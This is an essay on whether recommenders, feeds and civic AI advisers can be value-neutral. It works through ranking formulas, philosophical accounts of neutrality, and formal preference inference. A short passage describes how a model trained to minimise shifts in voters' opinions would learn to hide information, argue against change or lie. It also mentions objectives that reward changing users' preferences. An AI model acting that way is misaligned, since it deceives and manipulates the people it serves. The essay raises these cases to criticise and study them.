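# Can a recommender that never judges its users' goals be value-neutral? Objective functions in feeds, persuasion tools and civic advice

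## The claim that a recommender can serve any goal without taking sides

A recommender is a system that chooses or orders items, answers or actions for a user. Social media feeds, music services, news apps and online shops all use recommenders, and a chatbot that suggests how to fight a planning decision does much the same job. Designers usually present these systems as helpers that find what the user wants. Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether a government can help citizens pursue their aims without favouring some aims over others, and the same question now applies to recommenders.

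The strongest form of the claim is that the user supplies the goal and the system supplies only the means. Suppose a campaigner asks which of five public meetings offers the best chance of stopping a new road. This is a question of fact, and the answer does not depend on whether stopping the road would be good. A campaigner who wants the road built can ask the same system the opposite question and get equally useful advice. On this view, because the advice changes with the goal, any values in it come from the user, and the designer does not need to form a view about roads.

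Companies have made versions of this claim. In *Building a Better News Feed for You*, Facebook's head of News Feed, Mosseri (2016), wrote that the company was "not in the business of picking which issues the world should read about" and told users that they know what is most meaningful to them. OpenAI makes a similar promise for chatbots. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announces the company's public rulebook for how its models behave, says the models should help users reach their own best decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda, and work to understand their goals.

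Neither Facebook nor OpenAI has run a system that serves any goal without taking sides. Mosseri's post also set out Facebook's own ranking values, with friends and family at the top, followed by stories that inform and stories that entertain. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information in another context. For example, it should give the formula and the number to a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but refuse a user who wants the figure in order to buy enough explosives. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists three goals for the company's models, including empowering users and developers and preventing serious harm.

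A defender of the claim can accept all this. Rules against bomb-making limit which goals are permitted, but the system can still be even-handed among the goals that remain. The interesting case is therefore a recommender that never judges its users' goals. If that system still takes sides, something other than its refusals must be the cause.

### How a recommender turns predictions into a ranking

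Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe a design that most large recommenders roughly share. Moderators and their software first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then cuts what may be billions of remaining items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model gives each candidate a score, and the items with the highest scores go to the user, often after a further pass that breaks up runs of similar material. The score typically combines predictions of how the user will respond:

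score = sum over responses of (weight of the response × predicted probability of the response)

Many systems add other signals, such as the credibility of the source, but the weighted sum is the core of the personalisation. It is a simple example of an objective function, the quantity a system is built or trained to maximise.

According to the description that the social network X (2026) released with its code in May, a model estimates fifteen probabilities for each post, including the chances that the user will like it, reply, repost it, click, linger, follow the author, block the author or report the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The model does not produce the weights, although X says it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature and leaves relevance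 to the model. Somebody has to choose the weights, or choose another quantity, such as how many users return next month, and fit the weights to that.

A small example shows how much this choice matters. A feed has two items to place, and for each it has estimates of how likely the user is to click on it and how likely the user would be to call it worthwhile if asked.

| Item | Chance of a click | Chance of "worthwhile" | Score, clicks only | Score, equal weights of one half |
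|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Ranking by clicks alone puts A first. Weighting the two responses equally puts B first, by 0.25 to 0.20. If the weights add up to one, the items tie at 0.22 when clicks have a weight of 0.6, and A ranks first at any higher click weight.

The user is the same in both rankings. Even if both predictions were perfectly accurate, the order would still depend on the weights, so better data cannot determine which item belongs on top. The designer has decided what counts as evidence of the user's goal, without judging the goal itself.

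One reply is to let users set the weights. Facebook's "unfollow", "hide" and "see first" buttons gave users some control of this kind. But controls help less than one might hope. Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls raised satisfaction, and other research in which people failed to notice the large effects of working controls. They list designing controls that people will use among the field's open problems. Someone also has to choose the default for the many users who never change the settings.

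### Four things a recommender might aim at

Clicks are evidence of revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, while "worthwhile" ratings record stated preference, which is what the person says they want. Most commercial systems rely on behaviour because they have so much data on it. Measured use of a platform, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent, is usually called engagement. Stray and colleagues add that designers pick these behaviours because they think they correlate with value to someone, who may be the platform as well as the user.

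Engagement is thus a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what is wanted, and proxies diverge from their targets. Early recommenders that aimed for clicks rewarded attention-grabbing titles over good articles. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, recount how companies including Yahoo and Facebook turned to dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back. They warn that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They also point out that designers often cannot tell which values a metric represents, and that they tend to fix the problems they and their friends run into. This tendency weakens the claim of neutrality more than it may seem to, because it requires no bad intent.

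Dwell time can also measure satisfaction less accurately for some users than for others, even when the same formula is applied to everyone. If older people read more slowly, for example, a system that treats minutes as satisfaction will overestimate how much they like what they see.

Surveys also have problems. Respondents tend to give answers that will look good to others, the wording of a question affects the results, and users won't fill in a form after every post. Companies often compromise by surveying a small fraction of users and training a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. The "worthwhile" column in the example could come from such a model. Its values would still be predictions of stated preferences, with errors from both the survey and the model.

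Impact, unlike engagement, is the change in an outcome caused by a user's action, compared with what would have happened without it. If someone wants a cycle lane on their street, a feed that aims for engagement would show them cycling videos and arguments about drivers. A tool that aims for impact might point out that the council's consultation closes on Thursday and has drawn nine responses. The impact tool may serve the user's goal better, but it needs a definite outcome to aim at and an estimate of what the council would do anyway. That estimate is much harder to get than a click rate.

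### Three senses of "neutral"

Whether any of these systems takes sides depends on what neutrality means. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies to AI a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls. A system has neutrality of aim if its designer does not intend to favour any goal. It has neutrality of procedure if it applies the same rule to every user, whatever their goal. It has neutrality of effect if it leaves rival goals with the same relative prospects they would have had without it. Rawls thought no institution could achieve neutrality of effect.

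The political theorist Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), distinguishes the senses of neutrality with a simple scheme in which a state with certain intentions adopts a policy, which has certain effects. For a recommender, the intentions are what the product team is trying to do, the policy is the formula with its weights, and the effects are what happens to the causes and people competing for attention.

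In Patten's best example, a local authority opens a sports field to any group that signs up, on equal terms. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket. The softball players now have a place to play, while the cricketers have the same right to the field but are still too few for a game. The authority meant cricket no harm and applied the same rule to everyone, but it has left softball much better off relative to cricket than before.

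Feeds can do the same thing. Suppose item A in the table is an angry post against a bus lane and item B is a patient explanation of the case for it. A team that has never thought about buses ranks posts by clicks for every user. Its aim and procedure are neutral, but the post against the bus lane comes first. Equal weights would have put the post supporting it first, and we can't tell from the formula which ordering, if either, is neutral.

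Patten also shows that a single rule for everyone can favour some ways of life over others. He imagines a state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%. Every citizen faces the same tax code, and the state may have no view about which life is better, but the code still treats the two differently. It therefore lacks what Patten calls neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to be equally accommodating of rival ideas of the good. This standard is similar to neutrality of procedure but stricter. A feed that gives video double weight for every user is procedurally neutral, but it still helps causes that are better suited to video.

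The senses of neutrality also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Aims are hard to check, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* observes of state officials, who may have several motives at once. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about intent, adds that consequences are too uncertain to evaluate easily, and concludes that developers should approximate neutrality by degrees. A procedure is easier to check, provided the company publishes it, including its weights. Philosophers who defend state neutrality mostly set neutrality of effect aside, but a user whose cause fared worse after a platform changed its ranking will probably care about effects most.

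### Where a civic tool gets the user's goal

The claim matters most for civic advice systems, which help people decide how to vote, what to think about a policy, or how to pursue a political goal. Each kind of system takes in the user's goal differently.

A voting advice application is a questionnaire that compares a voter's answers with parties' positions and ranks the parties by closeness. The parties are the items it recommends, and the voter's goal is represented by responses to statements that somebody else wrote. A general chatbot has no questionnaire. People ask it which party to choose, and the model works from the wording of the question and whatever else is in the conversation. Other tools suggest or prepare political actions. MyCapitol.ai, for instance, lets advocacy groups track bills in the US Congress and see which issues lobbyists and donors are working on. According to the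 Congressional Data Coalition's *MyCapitol.ai, a digital advocacy platform*, it also uses the AI model Claude to draft letters, policy briefs and sample bill text. Its users have already chosen a cause, so of these tools it comes closest to only supplying the means to a user's goal.

Most citizens do not come to a civic tool with a cause already chosen. *For politics and governance in the US, does there exist a tool*, a request posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a program that would take a user's rough location and a few interest keywords, such as "housing", "animal welfare" or "cannabis". It would list current and pending laws on those subjects at town, state and federal level, with plain summaries of the current ones. It would also list the interest groups that usually support or oppose such laws, and ways to influence the laws, such as a step-by-step guide to taking part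 in a particular election. The tool would express no opinion on housing or cannabis, and would include groups on both sides.

One sceptical reply argued that keeping the information current would be a huge job, because the United States has over 3,000 counties and nearly 20,000 incorporated towns, cities and villages. It added that the tool would mostly benefit people already immersed in activism. If that is right, a tool open to everyone would mainly strengthen causes that already have activists, much as the open field helped softball.

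Another commenter objected to the keywords, arguing that sorting people by political interest encourages them to treat politics as an identity and a contest when they could be solving problems. The commenter proposed a tool in which users keep a daily journal of their activities, hopes and worries. An AI would look for troubles that government action plausibly causes or could relieve, point the user to a formal remedy, and help draft the documents. If a problem needed many people to solve it, the tool would connect those who shared it. It might also use dominant assurance contracts, in which people pay towards a project only if enough others join, and receive a small payment if too few do.

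A tenant has mould on her bedroom wall. If she enters "housing" in the keyword tool, she gets a rent control bill and the groups fighting over it. If she complains about the mould in the journal tool, she gets help writing a letter to the housing inspector. Neither tool judges her goals, and both arguably give her what she asked for. But the first directs her towards a political dispute over rent control, and the second towards filing a complaint of her own.

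A diary also favors some goals over others. Someone whose main political concern is the treatment of farm animals may never mention it in a diary about commuting and childcare, so a tool that starts from personal troubles will tend to miss goals people hold on behalf of others. The tool must also decide which troubles government plausibly causes, which voters of different parties disagree about. The commenter conceded that reliable AI judgment about political causation would be hard to build. The choice between keywords and a diary comes before any ranking, and the user does not make it.

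### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument can test whether the distinction between ends and means is sound and which sense of neutrality is worth wanting, but it cannot measure how strongly a recommender favors one side in practice. Formal theory can prove that no rule satisfies every condition in a given set. It can also show that an objective function creates an influence incentive, meaning that the highest-scoring policy is to change the user's preferences. These results are only as reliable as their assumptions about what people want and how those wants change.

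Experiments can measure effects if the comparison isolates the right cause. Stray and colleagues describe a study in which Americans who were paid to leave social media for several weeks became slightly less polarised on issues. An attempted replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina found more ethnic hostility among people who had stayed off for two weeks. Both studies removed access to the whole platform, including contact with friends there, so neither isolates the effect of ranking. Changing the ranking formula for randomly chosen users comes much closer to isolating it. Persuasion experiments can similarly vary a chatbot's goal and measure what people then believe or do.

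Observing deployed voting advice systems shows which parties they recommend and how consistent their answers are, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether the advice changed anyone's vote. Surveys record what people want from these systems and which answers they accept as fair. A majority can be satisfied with a system that disadvantages a minority, so approval is weak evidence of neutrality unless it is measured separately for each side.

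## Philosophical arguments on whether advice about means can be free of values

### Weber on what an expert may tell you

The idea that an expert can advise on means and leave the ends to other people is much older than recommenders. Its classic statement comes from the German sociologist Weber, in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture to university students on what science can do for them. His argument has three premises:

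1. Which means will achieve an end, and with what side effects, is a question of fact.
2. Whether the end is worth achieving is not a question of fact, because people's ultimate values conflict and no evidence can show which are right.
3. An expert can answer a question of fact without taking a position on a question of value.

An expert can advise on means without endorsing the end. A teacher can tell students which means their political stand requires and what side effects will follow. If the students find the means repugnant, the teacher can make them face the choice between accepting the means and dropping the end. Weber thought a teacher "cannot do more" without becoming a demagogue.

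Weber's argument is good, and it fits the campaigner who asks which public meeting offers the best chance of stopping a road. But Weber attached conditions that most recommenders don't meet. He thought a useful teacher's main task was to make students recognise facts inconvenient for their own party. He also thought that letting "the facts speak for themselves" was the least fair way to push a political position on a student.

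A ranked list can easily break these conditions. Suppose a lawsuit is the likeliest way to stop the road but could bankrupt the residents' association, while speaking at a meeting costs little but is less likely to work. Ranking the meeting first involves a tradeoff between money and the chance of success, and the campaigner may never learn that there was a choice. A chatbot can set out both options with their costs. But every action has countless side effects, and the designer needs a rule for which ones to mention. It is hard to see how anyone could write that rule without some view of what people care about.

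Weber wanted an even-handed teacher's course on religious history to serve both a devout Catholic and a Freemason. He granted that the Catholic would never accept an account of early Christianity that left out miracles, as a scientific account must. So even when the teacher favours neither student, the method suits the Freemason better.

### The case against judging users' goals

Liberals have good reasons to think a system shouldn't judge its users' goals, and none of the arguments above shows that it should. Adults are entitled to choose their own ends. Reasonable people disagree about which ends are good, and nobody can be certain of being right. A system that helps with some lawful goals and works against others replaces the user's choice with the designer's, which is paternalistic and wrongs the user even when the designer has better judgment. Fisher and colleagues give much the same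 moral and epistemic reasons for wanting neutrality in AI.

Another worry is about power. If a friend dislikes your campaign and refuses to help, you can ask another friend, but a company whose assistant serves a large share of the population can make the same refusal everywhere at once. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, asks which side the AI should favour "on every issue and in every election worldwide". Weber had a similar worry about lecture halls, where students had to attend for the sake of their careers and keep quiet, and nobody was present to oppose the professor. An assistant that talks to each user alone is closer to the lecture hall than to the streets, where Weber told professors to go if they wanted to preach politics, because other people could answer back there.

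These are strong reasons against judging goals, but they don't show that a system which never judges them respects its users' choices. In one of Weber's own examples, medicine rests on the assumption that doctors should preserve life, so a doctor goes on treating a dying patient who begs for release. The doctor needn't have judged the patient's wishes, because the profession's fixed aim overrides them. A fixed objective function can override users' wishes in the same way. A feed that maximises time spent will serve someone badly if they want to spend less time online, even though nobody at the company has judged that wish.

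A system designed to avoid goals altogether by keeping as many options open as possible fails people who want to commit to something. If an autopilot were designed only to preserve the pilot's options, its objective would favor continued hovering even while the pilot was trying to land.

Critics also object that neutrality is itself a value. Fisher and colleagues note that it presupposes tolerance and civility. Most liberals accept this and defend a neutrality of justification, which means the reasons for a policy must not rest on the superiority of one way of life. Fisher and colleagues allow that this may be possible for people who accept tolerance as a starting point. Someone who wants to suppress heresy won't accept tolerance, and the liberal has no neutral argument to offer them.

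### Whether a formula can contain values

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended a different kind of neutrality, summed up in the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill". On Pitt's view the values belong to the people who make and use a thing, and never to the thing. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. If artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, we must be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts.
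2. We cannot identify values by examining artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt was answering a famous story in Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which describes about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks from the 1920s to the 1970s, made them low on purpose. In Miller's summary, Moses wanted to stop buses from passing under them, and so keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches.

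Winner uses the bridges to argue that a design can favour one social arrangement over another without anyone passing a law or defending a policy. His reasons are that a structure's physical form makes some activities easy for some people and hard for others, and that most people see the form as harmless and never question it. Pitt replied that the blueprint of an overpass contains only numbers, and asked how the height of the bridge could be a value when the depth of the roadbed is not.

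The history behind Winner's bridge story, the most famous example of a design that favours one side, is in doubt. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, complains that social studies of technology hand down pious stories until they become almost doctrine. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that this doubt doesn't save Pitt's claim that artefacts *cannot* embody values, because one possible bridge of the kind Winner describes is enough to refute it. Heyndels is right, but showing that real designs often favour one side requires real cases.

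Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. Bars that divide a city bench into single seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, and they work partly because passers-by don't notice their purpose. So an object can embody a value that hardly anyone recognises. Miller also proposes a test, under which an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

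Heyndels finds Miller's replies unconvincing and offers another. Pitt describes a bridge as bricks, stones and pavement, but Heyndels argues that a proper description of an artefact must include what it is for. Evidence can establish an artefact's purpose, and therefore which values it serves. Heyndels adds that harmful functions can make an artefact value-laden even if nobody intended them.

A value is easier to locate in a ranking formula than in a bridge, because an engineer at X could point to the negative weight its software gives to reports. Miller defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, so the weight counts as a value. By Pitt's definition, a value is an endorsement that motivates people to act, and the values belong to the product team. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to define "value". Under either definition,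 the weights keep ordering posts after the team that chose them has left the company.

Miller's test would count few feeds as value-laden, though, because most weights have some other reasonable justification. A team may give replies a high weight because people who get replies tend to come back, but the same weight will favour causes that start arguments. For a user whose cause is losing ground, Winner's question about whom the design helps matters more than Pitt's question about where the values are.

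### How much evidence is enough

Weber's argument assumes that an adviser can at least state the facts without making value judgments. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, denies it. He was unimpressed by the usual arguments that scientists choose their topics and have human biases. A defender of value-free science can answer that choosing a topic comes before the science starts, and that bias is a failure to do science well. (The first answer doesn't help a civic tool much, since choosing which topics to offer is part of what the tool does.) Rudner's own argument is about a step inside science:

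1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question.
4. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

We would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Statisticians also decide how much confidence to require when they choose a significance level. At the 5% level, they accept a one-in-twenty risk of being wrong, and the data don't determine that figure.

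Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that the third step follows from the first two, but rejected the first. He argued that scientists should report probabilities and let other people act on them, without accepting or rejecting any hypotheses themselves. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus, and a doctor might want to give it to a child while a vet might want to give it to a pet monkey. The probability that the batch is safe is the same for both, but a mistake is far worse for the child.

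We can put numbers on this. Let *p* be the probability that the batch is safe, *G* the gain from giving safe vaccine and *L* the loss from giving contaminated vaccine, with nothing gained or lost by doing nothing. Someone who chooses the action with the higher expected value will vaccinate when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the gain is 1 in both cases, while the loss is 1,000 for the child and 10 for the monkey. The doctor needs *p* above 0.999, and the vet needs it above about 0.91. If *p* is 0.95, the vet should vaccinate and the doctor should not. A scientist who simply announces that the vaccine is safe, or that it isn't, will mislead one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve the problem, because that standard is too strict for everyone with less at stake.

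Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 0.95 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which requires the same kind of value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. He acknowledged that his view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a degree of confirmation. He conceded that these difficulties might defeat his own account, but he thought they could not make Rudner's correct.

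Among later philosophers, Wavell argues that Rudner's conclusion holds for applied science, where somebody will act on the result, but not for inquiry that only aims to advance knowledge. Civic advice is clearly applied in this sense. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Steele allows for other forms in which scientists might have to report their results, and appeals to the difference between private and public decisions. An adviser may privately hold a very precise degree of belief, but has to report it to a busy official as a round number or a word such as "likely".

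Jeffrey's reply works better for some recommenders than for others. A chatbot can tell a campaigner that there is roughly a 70% chance the council will count objections from outside the ward, and leave her to decide whether to write. A feed can't do this, because it has to put one post above another. Jeffrey noticed the same problem with skating on thin ice, where a person "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". He also mentioned another solution, making a separate decision for each user. A personalised system could do that, but only with information about how bad a mistake would be for each person, which most systems lack.

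Applying the same evidence threshold to everyone can also favour one side. Suppose a civic tool mentions only those effects of a policy that several good studies support. This rule favours the side whose claimed effects researchers have already measured. If a new kind of housing scheme has recorded building costs but nobody has yet studied its tenants, it will seem to have costs and no benefits.

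### Dewey on means that change ends

The arguments so far assume that a user's goal stays the same throughout, but the American philosopher John Dewey thought people were not like that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he held that conduct begins with impulses, which, unlike desires, have no fixed end and can come to be directed at many different ones. Small children, for example, are always in motion without any purpose in view. McDonald explains that for Dewey people evaluate their impulses before these become "ends in view", the aims that guide action.

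Applied to advice, the argument is that people settle on their ends partly by finding out what those ends would require. An adviser who selects the means people see therefore influences which ends they settle on, whether or not the adviser intends to.

Imagine a resident who is vaguely annoyed about traffic. A tool offers to write her a letter asking for a speed bump, which takes two minutes, but no help organising her street to demand a bus route, which would take a year. After a month she is campaigning for speed bumps. She chose that goal freely and the tool helped her pursue it, but she might well have wanted something else if she had been given different tools.

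Weber could accept most of this. He expected students to drop an end once they understood what it would take, and he saw that as a benefit of clear advice. He and Dewey disagree when the adviser chooses which means to show, because the revised end then depends on that choice as well as on the facts. Dewey's argument also doesn't establish how large the effect is. Miller discusses a similar claim, that holding a gun turns a person into a potential gunman. Miller carried a rifle for about three years of military service, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and carried a gun as a teenager, felt like a superhero and was sure he would eventually fire it. Whether a tool changes what people want seems to depend heavily on the person and the setting, so the effect needs to be measured.

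Dewey also had a standard for telling what people value. McDonald quotes him as saying that the measure is "the care he devotes to obtaining and using the means" to an end, rather than what a person says about it. This supports going by behaviour but gives little support to counting clicks, since watching a cycling video takes no care, while reading a forty-page transport plan in order to object to page 31 takes a lot.

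### Neutral effects, and what happens if you train for them

If means shape ends, a system that many people use will probably change how many of them hold each goal. *Embracing Contradiction* summarises how John Rawls and Joseph Raz reached a similar conclusion about the state. Rawls observed that institutions such as schools inevitably tilt the social climate towards some views of life, and thought it "futile" to try to counteract this. Raz argued that a state can't be neutral about the ideals people will adopt in future, because any serious political morality affects how well competing ideas of the good fare.

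Rawls's argument has two premises: lasting institutions influence what people come to value, and this influence helps some ways of life more than others. Together they imply that no lasting institution can be neutral in effect. Both premises are very plausible for schools, which teach children for a decade. They are less plausible for a questionnaire that a voter fills in for ten minutes before an election. A tool that small might be almost neutral in effect because it has so little effect. The argument applies best to the largest feeds and assistants, which people use every day for years.

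A recommender's effects are also easier to study than a state's. Researchers can measure at least part of a feed's effect with randomised experiments on ranking, but nobody can observe the same society without a state.

Stray explains why it is a bad idea to train a system to have zero measured effect on users' opinions. A developer could run many conversations about an election, record how far each one shifted the user's voting intention, and adjust the model to minimize the shift. People change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, but this training signal doesn't distinguish between them. The model would score best when nobody changed their mind, so it would learn to argue against any change, hide important information, or lie.

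Stray compares this with a known problem in robotics. If designers penalise a robot for every difference between a room's current state and its starting state, the robot avoids making a mess, but it also resists changes that people make. Similarly, a system penalised for any change in a voter's views would try to reverse doubts she develops about her candidate during a conversation.

Comparing each user with similar people who had no conversation would fix only part of the problem with the objective. The system would no longer have a reason to counteract arguments that users had met elsewhere, because those arguments would move both groups. But if a user asks what a ballot measure would cost and the true answer would put her off it, the system still scores better by leaving the answer out or adding something to offset it. Leaving it out would withhold the kind of inconvenient fact that Weber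 thought a teacher should supply. Averaging over all users would add another problem, because the system could push half of them left and half of them right and still score zero.

Stray doesn't treat a shift towards one candidate as proof of bias, because good arguments could have caused it rather than manipulation. Stray proposes judging an answer by "maximum equal approval", which means whether people on each side think it represents them fairly. An answer can meet this standard and still be persuasive.

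Patten's neutrality of treatment also avoids the problem, because it doesn't require equal results. Patten grounds it in people having a fair opportunity to live by their own values. By this standard the cricketers have no complaint about the open field, but supporters of a cause that needs four pages of explanation can complain about a feed that favours video. It is hard to say what equal accommodation would be. The four-page cause may do worse under any weights, because people don't like reading four pages. Someone still has to judge how much of its failure the formula caused, though this is a much smaller judgment than deciding which cause deserves to win.

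### Fisher and colleagues on approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality in AI is impossible, chiefly because every available response to a political question favours someone. Taking a side obviously does, but so does a moderate answer, because moderation is a political position too. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They also argue on technical grounds that training data and the people who rate a model's answers carry biases, and that because models produce their answers partly at random, even a model that is neutral on average can give a biased answer.

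The argument about moderate answers works against a system that gives its own opinions, but it is weaker against a tool that takes the user's goal as given, because that tool isn't looking for a midpoint between building the road and stopping it. The argument about silence applies to both. Road builders have lawyers and residents don't, so if a tool offers help to everyone without addressing that difference, the builders keep their advantage.

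They take from Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways of getting closer to it.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Can keep people from useful facts, such as a minority's legal rights |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts without a direct answer | Stating the current budget share for schools can look like endorsing it |
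| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Setting out all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | Giving a biased answer and labelling it | The answer can still influence people who read the label |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Answering alike for every user and for comparable topics | Leaves little room for personal advice |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring the user's own leaning | May reinforce the user's biases |
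| One system | System transparency | Publishing the system's known leanings | Reveals the bias without removing it |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leanings | Money and access may keep some views out |

A recommender that serves any goal without judging it comes close to reflective neutrality. Fisher and colleagues rate reflective neutrality well for usefulness, clarity and user control, but mark it as failing on safety and on fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. They rate uniform neutrality well on safety and fairness but poorly on user control. Under their scheme, then, a designer has to choose between treating people alike and giving them what they want. The conflict is less sharp if we distinguish the rule from its output. A tool that helps both sides of the road dispute gives them different advice by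 the same rule, which may not be a failure of impartiality.

Neutrality at one level also doesn't guarantee neutrality at another. A model that refuses questions about one party and answers questions about the other may look careful in each conversation, but it is biased as a system. Conversely, a diverse set of systems may be balanced overall even if every system in it is biased. Fisher and colleagues note that this diversity didn't exist when they wrote, because most models leaned liberal.

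The researchers tried the scheme on language models from 2024 and early 2025, comparing each response with the technique they thought suitable for that kind of question. GPT-4o set out several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it on about 21% of them, and Llama 3.3 did so on about 8%. The researchers wanted direct answers on statements drawn from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views 68.8% of the time.

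The last result depends on the researchers' decision that human rights are not a matter for balance, which meant that a balanced response counted as a mistake. Many people would agree with them, but deciding which questions are open is a substantive political judgment. The scoring is also open to doubt, because GPT-4o, one of the models under test, sorted the responses into categories, and a check by two people on fifteen responses per dataset reached only 75% agreement. The figures show how one could measure approximate neutrality, but they are a poor guide to which model is the most neutral.

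### Which kind of neutrality each argument concerns

Weber's argument and the objection to paternalism both support neutrality of aim. Weber also supports neutrality of procedure, because he offers the Catholic and the Freemason the same method. Neither argument supports neutrality of effect. Even if Pitt's thesis is true, it concerns only where values are located, and a formula that contains no values can still change which causes prosper.

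Rudner's argument concerns neutrality of procedure. A designer can apply one standard of evidence to everybody but has to choose the standard, and Jeffrey's reply removes that choice only where users can work with probabilities. The builder in Winner's story was not neutral even in aim. Winner's general argument, that a layout helps some people and hinders others, concerns effects and does not depend on bad intent. Dewey, Rawls and Raz are also concerned with effects, and Stray argues that training a system to eliminate its effects on opinion would make the system worse. Patten's proposal, like Rudner's argument, concerns procedure.

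Fisher and colleagues challenge all three kinds of neutrality. They doubt that a developer's intent can be verified, but a developer's aims could be neutral even if the developer can't prove it.

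## Formal theory of serving one person: which wants count, and when

The philosophical arguments mostly concern people who disagree with each other, but one person can also want incompatible things. She may want both to keep scrolling and to be asleep. She may care about things she never mentions, and next year she may want something else, partly because of what the system has shown her. Formal models help because a modeller has to write down every assumption, which makes it easier to find where somebody chooses which wants count.

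### Inferring wants from behaviour

Most recommenders infer what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning, the general version of this technique, looks for a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would explain someone's behaviour. To do this, it needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that behaviour alone can't supply that assumption.

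The formal model splits a person into two parts. The reward function *R* describes what she wants. The planner *p* is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour in every possible situation is *p*(*R*), which is all an observer sees. A theorem shows that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the person wants.

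Suppose a user watches arguments about a bus lane until midnight every night. Here are three explanations:

- She wants to watch them and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to be asleep and is bad at getting what she wants.
- She has no preference and watches out of habit.

All three fit the behaviour perfectly. More data won't distinguish between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

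Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't identify her goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does. Reversing both her goals and how she chooses, so that she wants the opposite and always picks the worst option, adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a user's goals from their exact reverse.

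This result depends on program length, which varies with the programming language, and it covers only "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely. The further claim that sensible explanations are more complex than silly ones rests on informal argument. But the problem of reversed goals is hard to avoid, because any language that can express a goal can express its negative with a few more characters.

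People do work out what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and they hope a small set of these would be enough for a machine. This makes the theorem less worrying in ordinary cases, such as when a music service assumes that users usually like the songs they replay.

The shared assumptions are least reliable in politics. Suppose a homeowner keeps supporting a tax rise that would cost her £400 a year. A civic tool designed on the assumption that people pursue their own financial interest will treat her support as an error and show her ways to oppose the tax. One designed on the assumption that people vote on principle will help her campaign for it. The tool needs one of these assumptions before it can serve her goal. Asking her helps, but her answer is also behaviour to be interpreted,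 so the tool still needs an assumption about when people describe themselves accurately.

### When more use means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies a platform that makes the usual assumption that people use what benefits them. The platform has no profit motive and tries only to make its users better off, but it can observe only how long they stay.

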